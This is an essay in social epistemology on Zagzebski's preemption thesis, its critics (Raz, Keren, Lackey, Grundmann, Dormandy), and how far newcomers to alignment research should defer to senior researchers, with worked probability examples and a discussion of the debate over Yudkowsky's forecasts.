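# Zagzebski's preemption thesis and how far alignment researchers should defer to experts

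## What the preemption thesis says and why Zagzebski holds it

According to the preemption thesis, when you rationally take someone as an authority and learn what they believe about a question, their belief replaces your own reasons on that question. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends this thesis in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Many of her critics prefer the total evidence view, on which an expert's belief is strong evidence to weigh with everything else you know.

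The dispute matters to people entering alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many of the field's questions concern systems more capable than any that exist, so nobody can yet run the experiments that would settle them, and results on present models may not hold for later ones. Suppose a newcomer concludes, after some months of reading, that a certain training method will not keep a much more capable model honest, but a respected senior researcher thinks it will. Many people in the field would advise the newcomer to keep building their own view. Zagzebski's thesis implies nearly the opposite if the senior researcher is an epistemic authority for the newcomer, meaning someone the newcomer judges more likely to reach the truth in that domain and whose judgment can therefore stand in for the newcomer's own. The newcomer should then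 defer, adopting the senior researcher's view because the senior researcher holds it.

### From self-trust to authority

Zagzebski's argument starts with the trust that people place in their own eyes, memory and reasoning. Nobody can check these faculties without relying on them. To test your memory, for example, you have to use perception or other memories, which are open to the same doubt. Philosophers call this the problem of epistemic circularity. Zagzebski's response, as Anne Baril explains in her review of *Epistemic Authority*, is that it is rational to keep trusting your faculties. Discovering the circularity creates dissonance, a felt conflict among your mental states, and deciding that your faculties are unreliable while still acting as if they worked would add to that conflict. Zagzebski thinks of rationality as a better version of what people do naturally, and people naturally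 trust their faculties and try to get rid of dissonance. She concludes that self-trust is both inescapable and rational.

If you trust your own faculties without independent proof, consistency requires you to trust other people's too, because theirs resemble yours. So another person's belief always gives you some reason to share it. The reason may be weak, and other considerations may easily defeat it, as Zagzebski grants in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). The reason is stronger when the other person is conscientious, by which she means using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth.

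In the third step she observes that some of these people are more likely than you to reach the truth in a given domain, and argues that the conscientious thing is to let their judgment replace yours there. The fourth step extends this reasoning to communities, and to moral and religious questions. This step serves the book's aim, which is to show that people who accept the modern value of autonomy can still have good grounds for accepting traditional authority over belief, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church. Zagzebski does set a limit in ethics. You can take a moral belief on authority, but you cannot get moral understanding that way, though other people can help you towards it.

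Baril doubts the move from self-trust to trust in others. Suppose someone offers you a cupcake for trusting yourself. That gives you no reason to trust Joe, even if his faculties are much like yours. Likewise, if you trust yourself because it relieves dissonance, you have the same reason to trust Joe only if trusting him brings the same relief. This is a good objection, and it threatens the book's larger claim that anyone who reflects on themselves is committed to authority. But a newcomer to a technical field can mostly ignore it, because they already accept that some people know more about the field. Zagzebski also argues that even an epistemic egoist, who trusts others only once they have shown that they deserve it, should accept her first condition for authority, which concerns only the odds of being right.

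### What the authority's belief replaces

Zagzebski offers preemption as an account of what it is to take someone as an authority. If the authority believes p, that fact is a reason for you to believe p, and it "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", as she puts it. Under a companion condition, content-independence, the reason doesn't depend on what the authority happens to believe. If the senior researcher had expected the training method to fail, the newcomer would have had just as much reason to expect failure.

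Two justification theses set out when a person has this standing for you, and satisfying either is enough. The first requires that you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to believe truths and avoid falsehoods if you follow the authority than if you work the question out yourself. The second requires that you judge the authority's belief more likely than one you work out yourself to survive your conscientious reflection, meaning that it will hold up as you go on thinking about everything else you believe, feel and remember. Zagzebski answers the worry that survival is a poor substitute for truth by arguing, in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), that surviving reflection is the only test of truth anyone has, because nobody can step outside their own mind to compare a belief with the world.

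Both theses are comparative, which causes a problem when the supposed authority is also unreliable. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Arnon Keren imagines an ignorant man, Al, who is very likely to be wrong if he works a question out alone and slightly less likely to be wrong if he follows Sue, a sophomore. That small advantage hardly justifies Al in believing what Sue believes. Zagzebski concedes that the first thesis needs some qualification for this reason, but Keren complains that she never supplies it. He proposes that you also need grounds for thinking that the authority has good reasons for the belief. The problem could easily arise in alignment research, where a senior researcher may forecast the behaviour of future systems better than a newcomer and still forecast it badly.

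Zagzebski uses "replaces" to mean that a person stops weighing her old reasons on the question at hand, though she still has them. Jennifer Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* recounts Zagzebski's example of stopping at a red light because the law requires it. A driver who treats the law as an authority still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she does not weigh these things in deciding whether to stop. Zagzebski adds that the old reasons still support other beliefs, on questions where the authority has no special standing. So a newcomer who defers to a senior researcher about the training method keeps whatever prompted the doubt, such as a small experiment that went badly, and can still use it on questions where the senior researcher has no such standing.

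Zagzebski denies that deferring to an authority means giving up one's intellectual independence, because she separates autonomy from self-reliance. Autonomy, for her, is governing yourself by conscientious reflection. If you conclude on reflection that someone else is more likely to be right, then insisting on your own answer goes against your best judgment, so she holds that authority follows from autonomy. You can also stop deferring. Zagzebski allows that a Catholic may reject a particular teaching after conscientious reflection, and conclude that the Church is no more likely than they are to be right on that matter. Someone who reaches this conclusion often will come to doubt the Church's reliability in general. Baril is only partly persuaded. She suggests that some people may best reach the inner harmony that Zagzebski prizes by working out their moral and religious beliefs for themselves,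 and that reflection would lead these people to rely on themselves.

### Raz and the track record argument

None of this shows that the authority's belief should *replace* your reasons. Zagzebski holds that trust in another person gives you a reason of some weight, and Keren asks why greater trust should not just give that reason more weight. Zagzebski's answer comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose theory of practical authority (authority over what people do) is the model for her own.

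In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify a person in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer is the service conception, on which authorities mediate between people and the reasons that already apply to them, as Benjamin McMyler explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014). A law or an order should reflect those reasons and take their place when people decide what to do. Normally someone has authority over you if you would comply better with your own reasons by following their directives than by acting on the reasons directly. Zagzebski's justification theses extend this condition from action to belief. Raz came to a similar view himself. McMyler quotes him as holding that people do not benefit from expert advice unless they let it preempt their own assessment of the evidence.

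McMyler thinks the parallel is imperfect because Raz's authorities issue directives, while Zagzebski's need only have beliefs. Zagzebski replies that an authority already knows better than you before telling you anything. Her version is more useful for a newcomer, who may infer what a senior researcher thinks from what that person chooses to work on.

Raz's argument for preemption uses the example of deciding whether to sell shares. All you know about a financial expert is that she gets such decisions right more often than you do. You might make up your own mind first and then give her answer extra weight whenever the two of you differ. Your rate of mistakes then falls to hers in the cases where the extra weight changes your mind, but stays at your own higher rate in the cases where you still overrule her. You match her record only if you let her judgment replace yours every time. Christoph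 Jäger (2022), in a handbook chapter also called *Epistemic Authority*, describes this track record argument as Zagzebski's central argument for preemption. She thinks it works for beliefs as well as decisions.

Suppose, for example, that the senior researcher answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the newcomer 60, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more or less likely.

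| | Newcomer right | Newcomer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher right | 48 | 32 |
| Senior researcher wrong | 12 | 8 |

The senior researcher and the newcomer disagree on 44 questions, of which the senior researcher gets 32 right and the newcomer 12. A newcomer who always defers scores 80. One who overrules the senior researcher on a random quarter of the disagreements, 11 questions, can expect to gain 3 right answers and lose 8, for a score of 75, which is still far better than the 60 they would score by never deferring.

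Raz's argument depends heavily on the word "random". Raz assumes that you have no other relevant information, so you can't tell which disagreements you are more likely to be right about. A newcomer who could pick out a set of disagreements and be right on more than half of them would gain by overruling the senior researcher on those. But across all the disagreements, the newcomer is right in only 12 of 44, or 27%.

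Zagzebski also cites studies of guessing, which Lackey reports. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the subject has to predict the next colour. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to match the frequencies, guessing green on about three quarters of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Zagzebski concludes that once you have identified an expert, you should follow their advice always, not just usually. The studies suggest that people lose accuracy by sometimes departing from the better bet. But someone watching the light knows nothing about the next flash except how often each colour appears, whereas a newcomer who has studied a question knows at least a little about it, so the studies illustrate Raz's argument without adding much support to it.

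The track record argument also supports deference however small the gap in reliability is. Jäger remarks that if one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, we would not normally call the first an authority for the second. Yet the second person would still be right two percentage points more often by deferring every time. So we cannot settle who counts as an authority by the track record argument alone.

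### The option of suspending judgment

Keren accepts preemption but thinks that the track record argument doesn't support it. Raz's shareholder can only sell or not sell, since not deciding has the same result as not selling, but a believer can believe the claim, believe its opposite, or suspend judgment. Suspending judgment is never the best outcome, but it always avoids the worst one, which is believing something false. An expert is also more likely to be wrong when you disagree with her than when you agree. Keren argues that if you suspend judgment in some of the cases where you disagree, you can make your error rate lower than hers.

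The 100 questions support his claim. A newcomer who suspends judgment on all 44 disagreements holds 48 true beliefs and 8 false ones, while one who defers fully holds 80 true beliefs and 20 false ones. Suspending judgment lowers the share of false beliefs from 20% to about 14%, but it gives up 32 true beliefs to avoid 12 false ones. It is better than full deference only if a false belief is more than about 2.7 times (32 divided by 12) as bad as a true one is good.

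Zagzebski replied in 2014 that the authority has three options too. The authority can say that the evidence is inconclusive, and you will still have the better record if you believe when she believes and withhold when she withholds. This is correct but doesn't fully answer the objection, because an authority who withholds on doubtful questions will still be wrong about some of the others. If her errors are independent of the newcomer's, they will still occur disproportionately where the newcomer disagrees with her. Zagzebski partly concedes the point. Following William James on weighing the value of truth against the disvalue of error, she says that a person who hates falsehood more than they love truth could reasonably withhold belief more often, though in the example they would have to hate falsehood a good deal more.

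How strong Raz's argument is for the newcomer depends largely on what the belief is for. It is strongest when the newcomer is choosing whether to spend the next year on the training method. This is like choosing whether to sell the shares, because putting off the choice means not working on the method. If the newcomer only needs an opinion, they can also answer "I don't know", which may be better for someone who minds being wrong much more than being ignorant.

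## How to judge whether someone is an authority for you

The newcomer in the last example knew that the senior researcher answers 80 questions in 100 correctly. Real newcomers to alignment research have no such figure, so they have to estimate how reliable a senior person is, usually before they can follow that person's reasoning in detail. If they estimate badly, preemption makes them defer more completely to the wrong person.

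### The evidence a non-expert can use

Thomas Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, counts someone as an expert relative to you if they judge a domain more reliably than you do, using that domain's methods and evidence. He adds that they must pass some objective threshold, since a student with a low C average is not an expert even compared with one who has a low D. This supplies the qualification that Keren found missing from Zagzebski's first condition. Because expertise is tied to particular methods, an astronomer can be far better than you at predicting a comet's return but no better at seeing it once it is in the sky. Likewise, a researcher who predicts well how today's models respond to a change in training has not yet shown any skill at forecasting much more capable systems.

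Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) is the standard account of how an outsider can recognise expertise. It lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments rival experts give, the number of other experts who agree, the opinion of people qualified to assess expertise (including those who award credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

Newcomers to alignment can find plenty of arguments, but if they could reliably tell which were best, they would have less need of an authority. Credentials don't help much in such a young field. Interests could bias people in either direction, because an AI company's employees have a motive to think its models are safe, and people who have built careers on the dangers of AI have a motive to think the models are dangerous.

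Agreement among experts is easy to find, but it can mislead if they didn't form their views independently. Suppose three senior researchers are each right 80% of the time, and two of them think a training method will work while the third thinks it won't. If their errors are independent, the majority is right in 80% of such cases. If one of the two took the other's word, there is only one independent opinion on each side, and the odds are even.

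Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because an outsider can check a result without following the reasoning behind it. For example, most people can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but they can see whether it happens when predicted. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey quotes, argues that experts are easiest to identify where such an independent check exists, and that ethics has none. Alignment has some, since researchers can test many predictions about present models within months. But nobody can yet test the field's largest claims this way, and those are the claims for which a newcomer would most want a track record.

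Deference is safer on what Goldman calls secondary questions, which concern the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. A newcomer can take a senior researcher's word about which objections people have raised to the training method and check a few of them in the literature. Whether the method will work is a primary question, and someone can know the whole debate without being a good judge of the answer.

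Even a good judge may not deserve complete deference, because you may know something relevant that they don't. Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), calls such a person a guru, whose opinion influences yours without simply replacing it, and distinguishes them from an expert, whose opinion you adopt whole. Katherine Dormandy suggests that a supervisor may be a guru to a PhD student. This seems right when the student has spent months on a narrow question and has results the supervisor hasn't seen. So before letting a senior person's belief replace their own reasons, a newcomer needs to ask whether that person is more reliable and already has the same information.

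### The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky

In 2022, people on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many alignment researchers use, argued about how far to defer to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and he had recently written that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time.

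Garfinkel bases his case on Yudkowsky's old forecasts. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel thinks these two forecasts were fairly clearly wrong and considers his other examples more debatable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team with little computing power building "a brain in a box in a basement", which would rewrite its own code and soon transform the world. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data, which have since been central to AI progress. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps.

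Garfinkel concludes that Yudkowsky has a record that is "at best fairly mixed" and tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel himself put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He calls his examples cherry-picked and says that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky.

This caveat weakens the argument a good deal. Zagzebski's test is comparative, and a list of one person's mistakes doesn't show how often he is wrong, let alone how often other people are. Yudkowsky has also disowned his work from before 2003. Garfinkel counts the nanotechnology forecast anyway, because Yudkowsky predicted then, as he does now, that a new technology would very probably kill everyone soon. That is a fair reason to give the forecast some weight, but it is only one case, and Yudkowsky was very young when he made it.

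The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the strongest reply in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He argued that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made any big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident. He would correct for this but still defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's. Ngo also pointed out that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This is weaker evidence, because some of that movement may be deference to Yudkowsky.

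Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve unusual weight. I can get an idea from you without also getting my estimate of its probability from you, and it matters a great deal whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Ngo doubted that the exact figure matters so much, because halving someone's confidence in a claim should rarely change which alignment project they fund. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah disagreed. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, preventing a catastrophic pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the others. If the chance is below 50%, AI risk reduces the value of that work by less than half. Someone choosing between the two fields would therefore act very differently depending on whom they believed.

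In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo (2022) generalizes his side of the exchange. He would have each worldview recommend a course of action, and then combine the recommendations, for example by giving each worldview a share of the money or time. He thinks that averaging probabilities can produce a conclusion that no worldview supports. Suppose one adviser thinks you have a 90% chance of getting into a certain university but would regret going, and rates the value of a place at 1 out of 10. Another thinks you have a 10% chance but would love it there, and rates a place at 9. Each thinks that applying is worth 0.9. Averaging the chances and the values separately gives a 50% chance of something worth 5, so applying appears to be worth 2.5.

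Ngo's proposal is closer to Raz's practical authority than to Zagzebski's version, because it judges advisers by how well their advice would work out. He grants that this is harder to measure than accuracy, so a record of predictions still has to serve as a proxy. He would give more credit in that record to novel, roughly right predictions than to precisely calibrated ones. The proposal suits a newcomer who can divide a year between two projects, but it doesn't tell them what to believe. They also still have to decide how much weight each adviser deserves, and lowering Yudkowsky's share from 50% to 30% would move a fifth of their year to something else.

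### What the forecasts of AI progress show

We now have much better evidence about who can forecast AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of results.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
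| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

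Todd predicted faster progress on the two tests than most forecasters did, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

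These results should make a newcomer cautious about assuming that a track record in one subject applies to another. Superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions much like these, with clear answers and deadlines, but their success didn't carry over to AI. The results also provide fewer separate tests than they seem to, because someone who expected fast progress would have done well on every line of the table, perhaps without understanding much about any of the questions.

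They also bear on Garfinkel's argument, because they show that cautious forecasters can be as consistently wrong as dramatic ones. But they don't confirm Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with little computing power. Fast progress is also compatible with both a high and a low chance of catastrophe. A company leader may have predicted the speed of progress very well and still be wrong about whether a training method will keep a more capable model honest. On that question, a newcomer would do better to look for dated predictions about how particular models would behave after particular kinds of training. Even those would be evidence mainly about models like the ones tested.

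### Closed groups, absurd claims and exploitation

Lackey objects that Zagzebski's conditions are too easy to satisfy. A woman raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's beliefs will survive her reflection better than any she works out alone, because the group has shaped the beliefs she reflects with. Zagzebski's other condition, which concerns the odds of being right, doesn't obviously help, since she would estimate those odds using the same beliefs.

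Grundmann, who defends preemption, accepts a result of this kind. He says that if a community has no contact with other moral experts, its members should follow their trusted pastor even when he teaches that women are morally inferior to men, because rational beliefs can be false. This may be correct about rationality, but it doesn't help someone who worries they are in such a group and needs evidence from outside it. Garfinkel had a milder form of this worry, that new community members may defer to well-known figures without realising how much others in the field disagree. Alignment researchers argue in public, so the danger is probably greater within a single office or circle of friends than in the field as a whole.

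Authorities can also say absurd things. Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour indefinitely. She answers that you may stop regarding the physician as an authority, because you trust your belief that you shouldn't take so many pills more than you trust your judgment of the physician. Lackey replies that this amounts to weighing the physician's word against what you already know, which preemption was supposed to rule out. If you always follow an authority except when you have strong evidence against them, you are following the total evidence view.

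Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, because once an expert's word has reduced your own medical reasons to zero weight, you can't use those reasons to dismiss the expert. But he argues that an expert preempts only your reasons in the expert's domain. You can still use logic, knowledge from other disciplines, and what you know about the opinions of other experts. You have never heard of anyone receiving such a prescription, so your physician almost certainly disagrees with the rest of the profession, and you can refuse the pills on that ground. Grundmann admits that a patient in an isolated community might have no such ground, and that following the prescription could then be rational.

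He is willing to accept this partly because true claims often sound absurd. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the contestant's chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but studies find that about 85% of people refuse to switch. So a newcomer shouldn't reject a claim that doom is nearly certain just because it sounds absurd, but they could reasonably point out that many other researchers give much lower estimates. And if a forecast of AI progress implies that the economy will grow many times over within weeks, someone trained in economics can use that training to question it.

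Grundmann's rule also assumes strong evidence that the person is an expert. Where that evidence is weak, he allows that their word may only partly undermine your own reasons, and you can then reject a claim because it is absurd. This exception probably covers most large claims about alignment, because nobody in the field has the track record that would justify complete deference.

Lackey also raises the problem of the predatory expert, who uses people's trust to exploit them. If a doctor describes abuse as treatment, a patient who has set aside her own reasons may have little basis for resisting. Grundmann's limits on preemption partly protect her. The doctor can't overrule her own knowledge that she is in pain, and evidence about the doctor's motives falls outside medicine, so she can still weigh it herself. But whether a procedure is normal treatment is a medical question, so she may need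 a second doctor to answer it. A senior alignment researcher may know far more than a newcomer about how models behave, but that doesn't make them an authority on how much unpaid work the newcomer owes them, or on whether the newcomer should keep quiet about mistreatment.

### When authorities disagree

Suppose two senior researchers disagree about the training method and the newcomer regards both as authorities. Lackey thinks no plausible guidance follows from preemption here. The newcomer can't adopt both beliefs, and choosing the better supported one means weighing evidence. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, as a jury treats expert witnesses, and judge them partly by how well they explain the subject and respond to questions. A newcomer can often judge these abilities without knowing who is right. They are useful in a teacher, but someone who explains clearly and patiently can still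 be wrong, and Lackey accepts that an adviser must also be reliable.

Preemption, as Grundmann restricts it, is more useful than Lackey allows. The newcomer can compare the two researchers using evidence from outside the domain, such as their track records, their interests and the number of independent experts on each side. Suppose one researcher is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, with independent errors. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the better one is right about 63% of the time. If the newcomer, who is right 60% of the time, independently sides with the weaker one, the better one is still right about 53% of the time. So the newcomer should follow the better researcher and ignore their own opinion.

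If two researchers who are each right 80% of the time disagree, they are equally likely to be right, and whichever one the newcomer independently agrees with is right 60% of the time. The newcomer can then rely on their own reasons, but without much confidence. This will be common in alignment, because a newcomer can rarely tell a researcher who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time. They can tentatively believe the answer that seems best to them, or suspend judgment. If they have to act, they can divide their time between the two researchers' recommendations, as Ngo suggests.

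## What to do with your own reasons once an expert has spoken

Suppose the newcomer has found one senior researcher who passes these tests and who thinks the training method will work. The newcomer has read a good deal about the method and has some reasons to expect it to work and more to expect it to fail. Zagzebski would have the newcomer set all these reasons aside, even the ones that support the senior researcher. Lackey would weigh them all together with the senior researcher's opinion. Katherine Dormandy has proposed a compromise, the proper-basing view, in which the newcomer keeps the reasons that agree with the senior researcher and gives the others no weight.

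### Keeping the reasons that agree

Dormandy imagines that a botanist leading your hike in the Alps tells you the purple flowers in a meadow are Bavarian gentians. Suppose you already thought so, because you had read about gentians and recognised the leaves. On Zagzebski's account, you should stop relying on your reading and believe it only because the botanist does. Dormandy finds this odd, since gaining a better reason for a belief doesn't seem to require giving up a good one. Even about action, Raz made a weaker claim, that a command excludes only your reasons against obeying it. He thought it better to refrain from killing because killing is wrong than merely because the law forbids it.

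Dormandy argues that if you drop your supporting reasons, you end up less confident than you are entitled to be. If the flowers are gentians, there should be signs of this besides the botanist's opinion, and someone who has done some reading will probably notice a few. So the flowers are more likely to be gentians if the botanist says so and the leaves match than if you have only the botanist's word. Dormandy limits this claim to informed amateurs, who know a little about a subject that outsiders can partly understand, a description that fits most newcomers to alignment.

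Discarding your own reasons also makes your belief less stable, because new information is more likely to upset a belief that rests on less evidence. If 50 of 100 people in a poll say they will vote to remain in the EU, ten more interviews that all favour leaving will lower the share from 50% to about 45%. If 50,000 of 100,000 people say so, the same ten interviews will change almost nothing. If you keep your own reasons and the botanist turns out to be a fraud, your reading still supports the belief. Lackey adds that people who have long relied on an authority may never have gathered other evidence, so they have very little to go on if they lose faith in the authority.

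A follower of Zagzebski could answer that they still have their old reasons and can return to them if needed. Dormandy replies that they may have forgotten those reasons by then. This is a good argument for writing your reasons down, but it doesn't show that you should be more confident today.

One problem with the proper-basing view is how it treats reasons that oppose an authority's view. Dormandy thinks they lose all their force, just as a tie's green appearance stops being evidence of its colour once you learn that the light is green. The authority has presumably considered your objections and kept her view in spite of them, but she has presumably considered your supporting reasons too. Dormandy in effect assumes that the authority has already used your opposing evidence but not your supporting evidence. Anyone who reasons this way will grow more confident when their evidence supports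 an expert's view and never less confident when it opposes that view, so on average they will be too confident.

### Letting the expert outweigh you

The track record argument seems to count against Lackey's advice to weigh all your reasons. The newcomer who sometimes overruled the senior researcher scored 75 out of 100, while one who always deferred scored 80. Lackey replies that this supports always following the expert, but not letting the expert's opinion replace your reasons. You could instead give the expert's opinion so much weight that it beats your other reasons every time, and you would match the expert's record without setting any reasons aside.

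This reply succeeds because the track record argument depends only on how often each policy gives the right answer, and the two policies give the same answers. They differ in how confident you end up, because someone who weighs their own evidence will be less sure when it disagrees with the expert. That can matter a good deal to a newcomer deciding whether to commit a year to the training method or spend the first month testing it.

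Lackey also argues that you can beat the expert's record by following her except when you know she is wrong. This is true by definition, because nobody can know something false. But the rule is hard to apply, since a confident mistake feels just like knowledge. Lackey offers two versions that are easier to apply: follow the expert unless you are certain she is wrong, or unless her claim is highly doubtful. Neither guarantees an improvement.

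Suppose the newcomer in the earlier example felt certain about 10 of the 44 questions on which they disagreed with the senior researcher. Overruling the senior researcher on those 10 would raise the newcomer's score from 80 to 82 if they were right on six, but lower it to 78 if they were right on only four. Grundmann cites work by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning which suggests that people who are bad at a task tend not to realise it. If so, beginners are poorly placed to judge whether their certainty is justified.

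One of Lackey's own examples shows why someone might prefer not to weigh an expert's word against their own reasons. Suppose you know that you are bad at recognising sexism and that a colleague is good at it. If you weigh the colleague's word against your own impressions, the prejudice that distorted those impressions may also distort the weighing, so you would do better to take the colleague's word for it.

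### Counting the same evidence twice

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann give the strongest defence of preemption, which doesn't rely on track records. They argue that learning what an authority believes also gives you reason to think that she has evaluated your own evidence better than you have. Her belief is then an undercutting defeater, which is information that stops a piece of evidence from supporting a belief without showing the belief false. For example, if some widgets look red and you then learn that they are under a red light, they may still be red, but you can no longer tell by looking.

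Grundmann applies this to Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein rejected the common-sense idea that two events either happen at the same time or don't. Her everyday experience seems to show that he was wrong, but Einstein had the same kind of experience and understood much better what it showed. If Sara adjusts his conclusion to fit her experience, she counts that experience twice and moves away from the judgment she has most reason to think correct. Grundmann thinks Sara should rely on the expert even when they agree, because she may have reached the right answer by luck.

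Dormandy denies that an amateur who keeps their supporting reasons counts anything twice. If a botanist tells you that some flowers are gentians, and you see that the leaves match your guidebook, the match is a separate piece of information for you. You would still have it if you discovered that the botanist was a fraud, so keeping it does make your belief more stable. But if the botanist examined the same leaves, and you have no doubts about her, the match doesn't make the flowers any more likely to be gentians than her word already does.

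Grundmann's argument depends on three conditions:

- You have no reason to think that you hold relevant evidence the expert lacks.
- You have no reason to think that the expert's judgment rests on considerations from outside her domain.
- You have no reason to think that the evidence permits several equally rational answers.

Grundmann expects laypeople to meet these conditions usually, but specialists often won't. He considers the moral philosophers Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot, and supposes that one was slightly more reliable than the other. It would have been a disaster for philosophy if the less reliable one had simply deferred. Grundmann answers that the conditions for preemption weren't met, because each had insights and arguments the other hadn't fully taken in.

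Whether you should still count your own evidence after an expert has spoken depends on whether she has already used it. Suppose, for example, that you start with even odds on a yes-or-no question, and an expert who is right 90% of the time says yes. The odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of yes. If you also have independent evidence that is right 70% of the time, you multiply those odds by 70/30 if it supports yes and divide them by 70/30 if it supports no. If she has already used the evidence, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

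| Your own evidence | Probability that the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, says no, and the expert has already used it | 90% |
| Right 70% of the time, says no, and is independent | 79% |
| Right 70% of the time, says yes, and is independent | 95% |
| Right 95% of the time, says no, and is new to the expert | 32% |

When an expert who is right 90% of the time has already used your evidence, preemption correctly leaves you 90% confident in her view. When your evidence is independent of hers, preemption leaves you too confident if your evidence counts against her view and not confident enough if it supports it. Dormandy's rule makes you 95% confident when independent evidence supports her view and 90% confident when it counts against it, so your confidence averages about 94%, which is higher than her 90% accuracy.

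So Grundmann and Lackey disagree less than they seem to. Grundmann lets you use evidence that the expert lacks, and someone who weighs carefully will give no extra weight to evidence the expert has already used. Lackey argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them. They still disagree mainly about what to assume when you can't tell whether the expert has considered your evidence, and Grundmann assumes by default that the expert has.

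Beginners are probably safer ignoring their own evidence by default, because they can easily misjudge how reliable it is. For example, an expert might say yes when a beginner's evidence points to no. If the beginner thinks that evidence is right 95% of the time, when it is really right 70% of the time, they will put the probability of yes at 32% instead of 79% and overrule the expert. If they had ignored their evidence, they would have put the probability at 90%, which is only 11 points too high.

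### A junior researcher with a new result

Suppose the newcomer has just run an experiment in which the training method failed. Nobody else has seen the result, so the senior researcher can't have used it, and the newcomer should let it count, though probably not for much. The experiment may show almost conclusively that the method fails on the model tested and still be a weak guide to much more capable models. If results like this one correctly predict whether a method will work on later models only 60% of the time, the probability that the method will work falls from 90% to 86%.

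The senior researcher may also have allowed for the result without having seen it. If she already knew that small models often fail in this way when larger ones don't, her opinion takes this into account, and the newcomer should stay at 90%. The newcomer can find out by describing the experiment and asking what she would expect before telling her the result. If the result surprises her, it is probably new evidence.

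If the expert examines the result carefully and still thinks the method will work, the newcomer no longer has evidence that the expert lacks and should go back to the expert's view. But if the expert only glances at the result, she hasn't weighed it, and the newcomer still has some reason to keep disagreeing. It would help to ask her how she explains the failure, since someone who has thought about it should have an answer.

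The newcomer also needs to check Grundmann's other two conditions. The senior researcher may expect the method to work partly because she thinks AI companies will apply it carefully, which is a judgment about companies, not training. The evidence about future systems may also be so thin that informed people can reasonably disagree. This gives the newcomer only limited freedom, because their own conclusion must also be reasonable, and an expert's disagreement is some evidence that it isn't.

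Assuming 90% accuracy is also generous for any forecast about much more capable models. If the senior researcher is right only 70% of the time, the newcomer's independent evidence is as good as her opinion, and the probability that she is right falls to 50% when they disagree. So complete deference makes most sense on narrower questions, such as whether a bug could explain the result or whether someone has already run the experiment. On these, a senior researcher is much more likely to be right and to know everything relevant that the newcomer knows.

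### When the authority is an AI system

Newcomers now put many of these questions to AI systems, and philosophers have begun to ask whether such a system can be an epistemic authority. On Rico Hauswald's account, an authority is whoever or whatever is better placed than you to provide reliable knowledge, so an AI system could qualify even if it has no beliefs. Moti Mizrahi objects in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025) that large language models can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility for what they say and nobody can hold them to account. In this debate, "bullshit" means talk produced without concern for whether it is true. Hauswald replied in 2026 in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, taking as his title the question of why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines".

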